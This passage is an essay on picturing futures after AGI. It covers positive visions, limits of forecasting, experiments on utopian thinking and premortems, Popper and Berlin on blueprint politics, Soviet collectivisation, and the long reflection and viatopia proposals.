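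| Vision | What would happen | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | AI creates so much wealth, and makes bargaining so easy, that cooperation pays better than conflict | Nobody gains decisive power first |
| Liberal pluralism | Communities live by their own values, and anyone may leave | Somebody can enforce the right to leave, even against powerful AIs |
| Waypoints | Humanity keeps its options open while it works out its aims | Learning more is worth the delay |
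| Cosmic bargains | AIs take most of the universe and leave humans a secure share | Humans have some leverage, or the AIs have their own reasons to offer a deal |
| Preference extrapolation | AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought better | The AI does this without distorting what people want |

Some of these visions describe a destination, such as a cosmic bargain that fixes who gets what. Others, such as liberal pluralism, describe a process and leave the result open. The leaders of AI companies mostly talk about cured diseases, cheap energy and less work. The survey treats these benefits as common ground, but they don't settle who governs or how people share power. Abundance also wouldn't end competition for status, since not everyone can be at the top.

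The survey's most important finding is that most visions describe a stable society but skip the transition to it, when AI is advancing quickly, the institutions for cooperation are incomplete, and it isn't settled who will hold power. In the abundance vision, for example, countries have little reason to fight once everyone is rich. But the vision doesn't explain what would stop them from scrambling for position just before that, when each country can see how much a lead might soon be worth. This gap matters because the argument for thinking quickly is mainly about choices made during the transition.

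In *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes*, one of the workshop's organisers writes that nobody has proposed an especially plausible path on which AGI arrives and human interests continue to count, and that the best available plan still seems to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

There may now be an exception. *AI 2040* (Tremlett, 2026) introduces "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario in which Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and colleagues give their best guess at how humanity should handle the creation of superintelligence. One commenter wondered who such scenarios were for. That is a serious question in light of Kingdon's work, because a proposal is of little use in a policy window if nobody near the decision knows about it.

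The survey draws almost entirely on writing from AI safety, effective altruism and analytic philosophy, and it lists religious and non-Western thought as work still to do. A wider search might find better accounts of transitions, particularly in studies of how countries adopt new constitutions or emerge from civil wars.

### How far ahead can anyone see?

A picture of the future is useful only if it is connected to what might happen. Lazar sets the limit at what he calls the technological horizon. The possible worlds within it are those that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about present AI and society. To stay within it, a forecaster extends existing systems in plausible ways and keeps the surrounding institutions roughly as they are. Beyond the horizon, almost nothing constrains speculation except logic and the laws of nature. Such speculation rarely supports any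 specific action, and better evidence will probably make most of it redundant.

Forecasts about familiar technology have a mixed record too. Lazar counts the warnings about discriminatory algorithms as a success. Researchers showed early that careless machine learning would discriminate against minorities and proposed remedies, and the harm so far has been smaller than their readers might have feared. He credits the warnings, though the harm would also have been smaller than feared if the warnings had been exaggerated. The failures he lists include predictions that the internet would trap people in echo chambers and that AI-generated content would by itself destroy democratic institutions. These forecasters inferred the effects from the technology alone and paid too little attention to how people would use it.

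Lazar suspects that even AI which transforms every part of society lies within the horizon. The companies now at the frontier will probably build it, using designs related to today's, in a world that still looks broadly familiar. This is a reasonable description of how the compressed decade might begin, but not of its middle. The first premise implies that the surrounding technology and politics would have changed enormously by then, and faster change makes any picture of the future go out of date sooner.

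MacAskill and Moorhouse concede much of this. They say that most future technologies might be ones nobody has yet imagined, and that new ideas are even harder to predict. In their thought experiment, even someone in 1925 who tried hard to predict the next decade would not have come close to foreseeing many of its main challenges. So the first premise gives people a reason to hurry, but also a reason to doubt that hurrying will give them an accurate picture.

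The best reply is to focus on the early part of the decade, rather than try to predict all of it, and ask conditional questions about that period. Lazar, for example, asks what would happen if AI agents could carry out complex tasks without supervision while a few large platforms still dominated the market. He concludes that the agents would tend to concentrate power further. That conclusion is useful before anyone knows how capable agents will become, because it identifies something that designers and regulators could change now.

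Lazar also recommends preparing procedures that people can adapt at short notice. He thinks that tracing step by step how AI would change existing institutions is better justified than imagining society ten years after the change. Most positive visions lack such an account of the transition.

MacAskill and Moorhouse favour preparations that would help in many different futures, such as better tools for forecasting and decision-making. They suggest agreeing in advance on a clear sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, for example AIs having automated half the work of machine learning researchers. Otherwise, a series of modest advances might never prompt anyone to act.

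They compare preparation to home insurance, which has to be bought before a fire starts. The comparison is somewhat too favourable, since insurers know what a fire is and roughly how often houses burn. But preparation can help even when the forecast behind it is partly wrong, because there may not be time to start again when better evidence arrives. A government can correct a flawed draft treaty as it learns more, but if it has no draft, it may still be choosing its negotiators when the chance to agree a treaty has passed.

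This reply supports quick work on the first choices and the route through them, though experiments need to test whether such exercises improve decisions. It gives much less support for picturing the society at the end in detail, since that is the hardest part to foresee.

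## Does picturing futures in advance improve decisions?

The case for picturing futures quickly depends on the assumption that people will choose better afterwards. Psychologists have tested parts of this assumption, mostly with students and online volunteers, and on matters much smaller than the arrival of AGI. Their experiments measure different effects. An exercise can make people keener to act without improving their plans, or improve their plans while distorting their sense of what is likely.

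### Do visions make people act?

*Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) tested whether imagining an ideal society makes people want to change their own. It began with questionnaires from 341 people in the United States and Britain. Those who valued utopian thinking were more willing to work for social change, but also more drawn to escapist daydreams.

The second study was an experiment with 201 Americans. Three groups described their ideal society before answering questions, and a fourth only answered the questions. The people who had described a utopia averaged 4.76 on a seven-point scale of willingness to do things like volunteer or give money for social change, compared with 4.34 for the fourth group. They were also less satisfied with their society and less inclined to call it fair, but no more drawn to escapism.

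In a third study, with 197 people, the comparison groups wrote about an ordinary day or about present society, so writing alone can't explain the difference. The result held, but people who described present society first and the ideal second were no more willing to act than the comparison groups.

All these results come from asking people, a few minutes after the exercise, what they would do. Real political action takes time and money, so they may not follow through. Someone who has just described a better society may also guess which answers the researchers hope for. The researchers didn't assess what the utopias contained, so a volunteer inspired by a terrible one would have scored just as high.

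Other experiments point the opposite way. *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (Kappes and Oettingen, 2011) argues that a pleasant daydream lets people enjoy success in advance, so they relax as if they had already achieved it. In the first experiment, 164 female students imagined wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half then kept fantasizing, while the others questioned whether the shoes were really so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, which rises when people prepare for effort, fell by about 1.7 points in the first group and hardly changed in the second. The effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation.

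In the second experiment, 50 students expected to compete for a $200 essay prize. Those who imagined winning felt less energetic than those who imagined things going badly. The difference might have arisen only because gloomy thoughts are stimulating, so in the third experiment the comparison group wrote down whatever they expected of the coming week. Students who imagined an ideal week still felt less energetic than the comparison group. A week later they also reported having coped less well, averaging 5.74 on a seven-point scale against the comparison group's 6.57.

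The result for the week is weaker than it looks. Only 40 of the 49 students came back, and six of the nine who dropped out were from the smaller, positive group. Two of the seven questions asked whether the week had gone better or worse than the student had imagined, and how disappointed they were. Students who had imagined a perfect week would tend to score lower on both, even if they got as much done. The loss of energy straight after the fantasy is better supported. A fourth experiment, with 80 students, found a larger drop when the fantasy was about meeting a pressing need, such as having a drink when thirsty.

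To reconcile the findings, Fernando and colleagues suggest that thinking about an ideal society may automatically remind people of what is wrong with their own. Daydreaming about shoes doesn't do this. The explanation is plausible but untested, because neither team measured the other's outcome. It fits Kappes and Oettingen's advice, quoted by the British Psychological Society, that people should do better with fantasies that include obstacles and setbacks. Most positive visions of life after AGI skip the transition, where many of the obstacles would be.

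Support for a change may also depend on what kind of future people picture. In *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013), 595 people across eight studies imagined the year 2050 after some change, such as legal marijuana, relaxed abortion laws or success against climate change. They rated how that society would differ from today's in crime, inequality, technology, values and people's character. Only the belief that people would be warmer and more moral was consistently associated with support for the change. If this holds for AI, promises of cured diseases and cheap energy might win less support than a believable account of people treating each other better. But the studies found associations, and people who already favour a policy may simply imagine kinder results from it.

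Frightening futures might also motivate people. *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics* proposes that a dystopia works as a condition people strive to avoid, but the experiments above didn't test this theory.

### Imagining that a plan has failed

The best-studied exercise for improving plans is the premortem. A team imagines that its plan has failed disastrously, and each member privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. The team then pools the reasons and revises the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method in *Performing a project premortem*, published in Harvard Business Review. He cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying why it will happen.

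Mitchell and her colleagues found that people who treated an event as certain to have happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who were told it might happen. Collins, in *The premortem*, compares this result with Klein's sentence, which managers and consultants still repeat even though it misreports the study. The study didn't assess how good the reasons were. A team that would have listed ten reasons might list thirteen, and the extra three might help save the project or might only blame bad luck in different words.

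Later studies come closer to the question. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 flu. Collins reports that imagining the plan had failed (a premortem) lowered the students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing its drawbacks or its pros and cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. These changes would be an improvement if the students had started out too confident, but confidence doesn't measure how good the plan was, before or after.

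The most informative test is a 2016 study by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins describes. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew which unexpected problems had occurred. A panel of senior academics scored the answers without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, made better changes to the plan, and were more likely to identify the problems that the original project had missed.

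This is much better evidence than a longer list because it checks the list against events. But the study covered only one scenario, and because teammates influence each other, it compared roughly 20 teams rather than 101 independent people.

Other researchers have watched teams carry out their plans. In *Improving Planning*, a thesis, 52 Army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises. They did a premortem before half of the exercises and the standard military review before the rest. *Premortem light*, a talk on what appears to be closely related work, reports that teams made better plans and fewer errors with a short premortem than with their usual method, and took no longer overall. A field exercise shows within an hour whether a plan was good, but it might take decades to find out whether a constitution for advanced AI works.

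The largest set of studies, Gandhi (2021), is also the least encouraging. It compared premortems with imagining success, imagining the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, and doing nothing. In three preregistered studies and a pilot, 2,345 people made predictions about themselves. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but they also made people more likely to blame an imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, than on their own skill or effort. They did not affect whether people acted to improve their results.

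These people worked alone, while the engineers and cadets worked in teams. That may explain much of the difference, because a premortem is partly meant to let worried colleagues speak up. In one of Klein's examples, a previously silent team member pointed out that the software they were writing for air-campaign planners would run badly on laptops in the field. The developers already knew of a shortcut that would fix the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

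Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run premortems in government, warn that news of the exercise can leak and undermine support for a strategy. They also warn that opponents can use it to weaken the strategy, or to delay it by trying to remove every risk. To avoid this, they held theirs quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. That may well be sensible, but it leaves researchers and the public with nothing to examine.

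### Why a good story seems likely

The extra reasons that people find when they imagine an outcome can also make it seem more probable than it is. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists to work through scenarios for the future of countries they studied, including some in which Canada broke up. After imagining in detail how different outcomes could come about, they gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%, although only one of the outcomes could happen. The effect was strongest among open-minded experts, who usually forecast better than their colleagues, because they could see something plausible in every story.

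In an invented example, an expert gives Canada a 20% chance of breaking up and an 80% chance of staying together. She then imagines three separate routes to a break-up and judges them 15%, 15% and 10% likely. These add up to a 40% chance of a break-up, so if she leaves her other estimate at 80%, the total is 120%. Scaling both estimates down to total 100% lowers the chance of a break-up to 33%, which is still well above her original 20%, even though she has learned nothing new about Canada.

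Each step added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely, because that step might not happen. A scenario with five steps, each 80% likely if the previous ones happen, has only about a one in three chance of happening in full. But the added detail also makes the scenario easier to picture, and people tend to think that what they can easily picture is more likely.

Comparing alternatives can reduce the bias. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reports three experiments in which people explained either one or two possible outcomes of an event, then judged what would happen. Explaining a second plausible outcome made people less biased towards the first, even when the second wasn't its opposite. Tetlock's experts also considered several outcomes, so considering several is not enough on its own. People picturing futures should probably write down their probabilities before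 they start, make sure they add up to 100% afterwards, and explain any large change by something they learned.

### What has happened with scenarios about AI

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, describes month by month how AI might automate its own development and far surpass human ability by the end of 2027. Unusually for a scenario, it included enough numbers for readers to check its accuracy. For example, it predicted that AI agents would score 85% on a well-known set of programming problems by mid-2025, when the best published scores were around 75%. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland concluded that progress on the numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a year of progress in the scenario would take about a year and a half. They judged most of the other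 predictions to be on schedule.

That is a respectable result, and they deserve credit for publishing a miss. But they graded their own predictions, and deciding whether a prediction without a number is "on schedule" takes some judgement. The grades also cover only the first nine months, which were the easiest to foresee. The parts that matter most for policy, in which the company and the government decide whether to slow down, come much later in the story.

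A scenario's accuracy also differs from its usefulness. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, but it is unknown whether it changed or improved any of his decisions.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, tried to get people to imagine good futures. Its 2022 worldbuilding contest offered up to $100,000 in prizes for hopeful but plausible visions of 2045, set in worlds where AGI had existed for at least five years. Entrants had to submit a timeline of events from 2022 onwards, two short stories about a day in someone's life, answers to questions about how their world worked, and a piece of art or other media. The institute published the finalists' worlds and made a podcast series with the winning teams.

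Requiring a timeline was good because it made entrants explain how their world came about. But the rules also specified that there had been no major war or other global catastrophe, and that the United States, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance of power. Entrants therefore didn't have to explain how the world had managed this, which is much of what makes the transition hard. The contest produced varied futures, but it didn't measure whether writing or reading them changed anyone's decisions.

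Role-playing exercises come closer to practice because players must respond to one another. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams act as governments and companies racing to build advanced AI. A 2024 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years to describe patterns in how people played. These patterns could suggest where real negotiations might fail, but the paper doesn't compare players' later decisions with those of people who never played. No published study seems to have made that comparison among officials for any AI scenario or tabletop exercise.

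Some organisations still recommend scenario exercises to governments. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*, which accompanies ten of the Centre's own scenarios, urges policymakers to combine such exercises with specific, quantified projections. This fits the evidence on judgement, since projections of this kind can be checked, unlike many stories. But the recommendation isn't evidence that officials who follow it make better decisions.

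### From a torpedo to a society

The engineers in the torpedo study all wanted the torpedo to work. A premortem depends on this kind of agreement, because people can't list the reasons for a failure until they know what would count as one. Citizens may not agree on what would count as a failure with AI. If a strong world authority prevented every war, some people could call it a success while others called it a dictatorship. A team of like-minded people would never discover this disagreement, however many reasons it listed. It would be better to give the same proposal to groups with different aims and ask each group to explain how the proposal had failed.

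The people who imagine a future are often not the ones who decide. A cadet who notices a flaw in a plan can fix it immediately, but a researcher who notices one in a treaty has to persuade ministers, who then have to persuade other countries, some of which may benefit from the flaw. None of the experiments included such a conflict of interest.

If a country holds a scenario exercise and then handles AI well, nobody can rerun the decade without the exercise to see whether it helped. Researchers could still test parts of the question. They could randomly assign officials to a scenario exercise or to ordinary preparation, give both groups a disguised historical case, and see which group better anticipated what happened. They could also score both groups' forecasts for the coming year and count how many officials revised an actual draft rather than just saying they would.

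A government needn't wait for those results before trying a premortem, since looking for faults in a draft takes only an hour and the best team studies are encouraging. There is much less reason to trust the sense of direction people get from imagining an ideal society. The experiments suggest that imagining one may make people more willing to act, but nobody has shown that it makes them better at choosing what to aim for.

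## How do hasty visions of a good future go wrong?

If imagining an ideal society makes people keener to act, a bad ideal can lead them to do harm. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that governments which set out to build an ideal society tend to become dictatorships, even when the ideal is attractive and the people pursuing it mean well.

### Popper's argument against blueprints

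Popper objected to the utopian method more than to any particular ideal. By his definition, quoted in the blog post *Popper's Critique of Utopianism and Defence of Negative Utilitarianism* (2018), utopians first try to get clear about "our ultimate political ends" and only then look for the means. This sounds sensible, since people usually plan a house before building it.

The first problem is agreeing on what a good future looks like. Two people who disagree about whether a drug works can run a trial, but no trial will show whether a society should put piety above freedom. Popper says in *Utopia and Violence* that people can settle a dispute by argument or by violence. If argument can't settle which ideal is right, utopians with rival ideals have to convert each other or fight.

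If one group wins, it still needs decades to rebuild a whole society, and agreement on the aim may not last that long. Suppose 70% of people support a forty-year plan, 3% of the remaining supporters turn against it each year, and nobody new joins them. The plan loses its majority after about 11 years, so the government spends the other 29 imposing it without majority support. If a later government changes course, the earlier sacrifices may have been for nothing. The planners therefore have a strong reason to stop people from reconsidering.

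Rebuilding a society to fit a plan hurts people, and they complain. The planners would never finish if they stopped for every complaint, so they learn to ignore them. Some complaints are selfish, but others are the first reports that the plan is failing, and a government that has stopped listening can't tell them apart. Since everyone else has already sacrificed for the promised future, anyone who objects seems to be sabotaging it.

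The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives two more of Popper's reasons. When a government changes everything at once, it can't tell which change caused which effect, so it has to improvise. And when people don't behave as the plan assumed, the planners try to change the people to fit the plan.

Popper preferred piecemeal reform, in which a government changes one institution, watches what happens and adjusts. He wanted reform to reduce suffering rather than create happiness, because he thought people could agree more easily about poverty, disease and war than about the ideal life.

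His first step is stronger than it needs to be. Arguments about aims sometimes change minds, as they did about slavery. But the rest of the case requires only that agreement will be incomplete and won't last, which is hard to deny.

AI would change the second step. If it let a government carry out the same plan in five years, about 60% of people in the example would still support it at the end. This speed would not fully answer Popper, though, because harms that take ten years to appear would show up only after the work was finished.

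### Soviet collectivisation

In the late 1920s, most people in the Soviet Union lived in peasant households that farmed small plots. The Communist Party wanted to merge the plots into collective farms, which it expected to produce more and feed the growing cities. The first five-year plan, approved in spring 1929, assumed that only a minority of households would join by 1933.

Stalin then sped up collectivisation. A decree of 5 January 1930 called for it to be largely complete in the main grain regions as early as that autumn, and local officials competed to finish first. The share of peasant households in collective farms rose from about 4% in June 1929 to more than half by March 1930. Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over. On 2 March, Stalin published an article, "Dizzy with Success", that blamed local officials for going too far. Peasants were then able to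 leave, and so many did that the share fell below a quarter by the summer. The government had learned that these peasants didn't want to be in collective farms, but it soon resumed the campaign.

The Soviet police deported about 1.8 million people in 1930 and 1931 as "kulaks", supposedly rich peasants. By 1933 the country had lost about half of its horses, which pulled most of the ploughs. The state kept taking grain from the villages and exporting some of it, and in 1932 and 1933 millions of people starved, above all in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and southern Russia. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the deaths from collectivisation at about 10 million. Many historians estimate that the famine alone killed roughly five to eight million.

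In April 1933, the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to Stalin about starvation and torture in his district. Stalin sent some grain, but replied that the farmers were committing sabotage and waging a "quiet" war against Soviet power. The 1937 census counted millions fewer people than the leadership expected. The government annulled the census, arrested the statisticians in charge, and had some of them shot.

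This fits Popper's account closely, but one case can't show that the vision caused the disaster. Stalin also wanted grain for export and control over the countryside, and he might have used similar methods without any picture of an ideal society. Popper himself regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he wrote his book. The full horrors were not yet widely known, but if even he could misclassify this case, his distinction may not give much warning in advance.

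In January 1930, people could have seen a more practical warning sign. The government had moved the deadline up by years, and the people affected had no safe way to object.

### Good things that conflict

Popper doubted that people could prove which ideal was right. Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford, thought that no ideal could contain everything worth having. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he wrote that once people agree on ends, the only questions left are technical ones, a remark quoted in Cornelissen's *Politics between philosophy and polemics* (2014). Berlin added that "experts or machines" could settle such questions.

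Isaiah Berlin didn't expect political questions to disappear, because genuine values conflict. Complete freedom for the strong can destroy the weak, and strict justice can leave no room for mercy. Someone who chooses between such values loses something of real worth, however wisely they choose. Berlin also saw that belief in a perfect solution is dangerous, because almost any sacrifice seems justified if it would make everyone happy forever.

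A hasty vision of a good future can promise things that conflict, such as complete safety and complete privacy, and leave out the decision that somebody will have to make between them. Greater wealth would end some conflicts, since a rich enough city can build both a hospital and a concert hall. But if an AI prevented most domestic violence by listening in every home, nobody could have a private conversation there, and no amount of money would change that.

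Berlin's argument rules out a perfect society but allows for a better one. People who value both safety and privacy can still prefer some mixtures to others, and different communities can try different mixtures. The danger in a hurried vision is that the people forming it may not notice what they are giving up.

### How one moral error could cost most of the value

Even a future that nearly everyone enjoys might fall far short of what was possible. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), which Fin Moorhouse wrote with MacAskill, describes a "common-sense utopia" in which war has ended, nature has recovered, and a hundred billion people live happily, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others.

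The essay then describes moral errors these people might not notice. They might own digital minds the way people own software today. They might fill the world with machines that feel constant bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or freedom, which would be a disaster unless pleasant experience is all that matters. Or they might ban some of the most valuable experiences as unnatural. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know the right answers, but they point out that past societies had slavery and denied women basic rights, and that even the victims often didn't see this as wrong.

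One flaw could matter so much because the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. In a simple model with five factors, each is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The average of each factor is 0.5, so the average product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than 75% of the others scores only 0.034, while one better than 99.9% scores 0.48.

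In the same model, only about 1.5% of futures score at least half as high as the 99.9th-percentile future.

The next table uses ten factors instead. It compares multiplying them with averaging them, which amounts to adding them with equal weights.

| Scores on the ten factors | Value if multiplied | Value if added |
|---|---|---|
| All at 80% | 11% | 80% |
| All at 90% | 35% | 90% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 10% | 91% |
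| Nine at 80%, one at 10% | 1% | 73% |

If value adds up, a society that does fairly well on everything is close to the best, and one terrible flaw removes at most a tenth of the total. Most decent futures would then be good enough, and people could give up one value completely in exchange for modest gains in others. If value multiplies, giving up one value completely leaves the future with no value at all. In the last row, raising the weak factor from 10% to 80% makes the future eight times as good, while raising one of the other nine to 100% makes it only 1.25 times as good.

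People who imagine a good future in a hurry tend to think about two or three values and forget the rest. This is much more dangerous if the values multiply than if they add up, because a future that does very badly on one forgotten value would then be worth little overall, even if it does well on the others.

Neither multiplying nor adding the components of a future's value is obviously right. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplying by pointing out that chronic pain can spoil a life that is otherwise going well. But a friendship in one city doesn't lose its worth because of an injustice in another. It might be best to multiply within a society and add across societies. If a hundred separate societies of equal size made different mistakes, any one mistake would affect only 1% of the total. That would favour variety, though variety wouldn't help with an error they all shared.

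The model also assumes that the factors are independent, but a society that is good at noticing its mistakes would probably do well on many factors at once. If all five factors always had the same score, the average product would be about 0.17, more than five times the average with independent factors. Being good at finding and correcting errors might therefore matter more than getting any single factor right at the start.

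Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitive. By their definition, a future is less than half as good as the best one if a coin toss between the best future and human extinction would be better. Many people would choose the common-sense utopia over that coin toss. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue at length that the moral theories that support this choice have serious problems, but anyone who trusts the intuition more than moral theories has a reason to doubt the multiplication.

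### Whose future is it?

Large organisations usually produce the visions of the future that influence policy. The scholar Sheila Jasanoff calls these sociotechnical imaginaries, which she defines as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people believe science and technology can bring about. A national AI strategy can qualify because officials repeat it and fund it.

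*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligence could kill everyone and wants a worldwide "off switch" for its development. The investor Marc Andreessen predicts growing abundance if governments leave technology and markets alone. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants research to serve marginalised communities and believes they should be able to refuse harmful systems.

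In Oldenburg and Papyshev's reading, MIRI's proposal favours central coordination and gives authority to experts, Andreessen's gives it to entrepreneurs, and DAIR's gives it to communities that researchers have usually left out. All three also treat the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the proposed remedy, which makes other policies seem pointless.

The comparison uses only one text for each camp, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers. They are also too quick to call all three texts deterministic. A warning that things will end badly unless we act may simply be correct. But it is useful to ask who would gain power if people believed a given vision.

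AI companies publish visions too. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that without enough infrastructure, AI would become a scarce resource that people fought wars over and that mostly served the rich. His remedy was abundant chips and energy, which OpenAI needs for its business. Mark Zuckerberg's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) predicts that glasses that see what their wearers see and hear what they hear will become people's main computers. His company, Meta, sells smart glasses. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is mostly about curing diseases and ending poverty, but it also calls for democracies to secure a lead in AI, partly by restricting their rivals' access to chips. That would benefit American AI companies, including his own, Anthropic.

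A claim can be true even if the company making it stands to profit. Computing power may be scarce, and cures would be welcome whoever profited from them. Amodei even wrote that companies which dwell on AI's benefits can sound like propagandists. It is fairer to ask who gains if people act on the vision and the promised future never arrives. If a government hurries through permits for data centres because it expects cures for cancer, the company gets its data centres whether or not the cures arrive. The government could reduce this problem by tying later permits to results.

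### When fear does the steering

Frightening visions can also lead people to act too quickly. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, and it helped persuade the United States to start its own programme. In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but almost everyone else stayed. The laboratories and plans also remained, although the danger that had justified them was gone, and the United States dropped two of the bombs on Japan the following August.

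In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever, another founder, warned Musk that OpenAI was meant to avoid an AGI dictatorship, but that the structure Musk wanted could give him complete control of AGI. In 2021, former OpenAI employees with their own safety concerns founded Anthropic. The decisions to found these companies may each have been defensible, but together they added competitors to a race that many of the founders had feared.

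An "off switch" of the kind MIRI proposes would carry its own risk. To stop any dangerous project in the world, an agency would need to know where the large data centres were and have the power to shut them down. If it could also grant exemptions, it could end up protecting the only remaining superintelligence project. This objection isn't decisive, because the danger the off switch addresses might be worse, but it is a reason to settle the agency's limits before creating it. For example, inspectors could monitor chips but not conversations, and their powers could expire unless member states renewed them.

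Fear of moral error can also do harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a society could become so anxious to avoid mistakes that it turns overbearing and paranoid, and stifles the openness it needs to improve.

### What visions are good for

Popper suggests that grand social philosophies attract intellectuals because they express "a deep-felt dissatisfaction" with a world that can't live up to our ideals (quoted by DBx, 2020, on the blog Cafe Hayek). He meant this as a diagnosis, but the dissatisfaction is sometimes justified, and a vision can help people see why.

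Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), which gave utopian writing its name, attacks England for hanging people whom poverty had driven to steal. On More's imaginary island, people own everything in common and work six hours a day. They also keep slaves, and they enslave anyone caught twice travelling without permission. More's criticism of England has lasted much better than his alternative, and readers could learn from that criticism without wanting to build the society he imagined.

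Visions can also help when many large problems arrive together. Popper's rule is to deal with the most urgent suffering first. Suppose AI puts millions of people out of work, makes it easier to engineer a deadly virus, and raises the possibility that some digital minds can suffer, all in the same year. Only unemployment is certainly hurting people already, so it would probably come first under the rule. But the virus could kill far more people, and nobody knows how to count the digital minds. To rank the three problems, a government has to compare the futures that would follow from neglecting each one.

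The remedies may also depend on one another. In 1942, the economist William Beveridge published a plan for social insurance in Britain. He named five "giants" to defeat: want, disease, ignorance, squalor and idleness. He said his insurance scheme would work only alongside allowances for children, a national health service and policies to prevent mass unemployment. A reformer who looked at insurance alone would have missed these dependencies.

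Popper could accept much of Beveridge's approach. He allowed that a piecemeal reformer might have a picture of an ideal society, so long as they concentrated on the worst present evils. Beveridge's picture was mostly a list of evils. But the reforms that followed were large. The health service and the new national insurance scheme both began on 5 July 1948. When the health service cost more than expected, Parliament allowed charges for dentures and spectacles in 1951.

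Beveridge's plan also contained a moral error that few politicians of the time treated as one. He assumed that most married women would depend on their husbands, and those who had jobs could pay lower contributions in return for fewer benefits of their own. Many reached old age with little or no pension in their own right. Parliament began to close that option in the 1970s, about thirty years after the scheme started. That was slow, but women could vote and campaign throughout, and Parliament always had the power to change the scheme.

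## Can a society settle the conditions first and its final aims later?

Britain could correct Beveridge's mistake about married women because voters and Parliament kept the power to change his scheme. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill want civilisation as a whole to keep a similar power. People would first secure the conditions in which they can find and fix moral errors, and only later decide what civilisation should aim for.

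### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity first reach "existential security", then hold a long reflection on its aims, and then act on its conclusions. Existential security means that the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. Such a catastrophe could be extinction, or a collapse or dystopia from which humanity could never recover.

The reason for waiting is that thoughtful people have often been confidently wrong about morality. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. If people today are making equally serious errors, they could carry those errors to other star systems or build them into redesigned human bodies. MacAskill once imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what matters, a period he considered almost nothing beside a future of billions of years. Ord wants people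 to be confident about the broad shape of their aims before each irreversible step, but he doesn't require a complete answer.

EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects suggested lengths for the reflection, from centuries to millions of years. A longer reflection requires a much lower risk per century, because a catastrophe has more time to happen. The last column below shows the highest constant risk per century that would give humanity a 90% chance of reaching the end of the reflection.

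| Who suggested it | Suggested length | Length used here | Highest risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord (2020) | Centuries or more | 300 years | 3.5% |
| Wei Dai (2019) | Thousands or millions of years | 3,000 years | 0.35% |
| Hilary Greaves and colleagues (2019) | Perhaps tens of thousands of years | 30,000 years | 0.035% |
| William MacAskill (2018) | Perhaps a million years | 1 million years | 0.001% |

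Ord puts the risk for the present century at about one in six. People would have to cut that risk about fivefold to reflect for 300 years, and about 16,000-fold to reflect for a million. A steadily falling risk would help. In Ord's example, quoted in *What is existential security*, the risk starts at 1% per century and shrinks by a tenth each century, which gives humanity a better than 90% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. But the institutions that kept the risk falling would have to last longer than any government in history has, so they would be a kind of lock-in.

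### Viatopia

In January 2026 MacAskill proposed a more general idea, viatopia. A society in this state hasn't settled its final aims, but it is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible one. He compares it to high ground that lost travellers should climb to see around them, even if they don't yet know where to go. A long reflection would be one kind of viatopia, but other kinds need not involve a pause. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* adds that superintelligence could do so much thinking that the reflection might take little calendar time.

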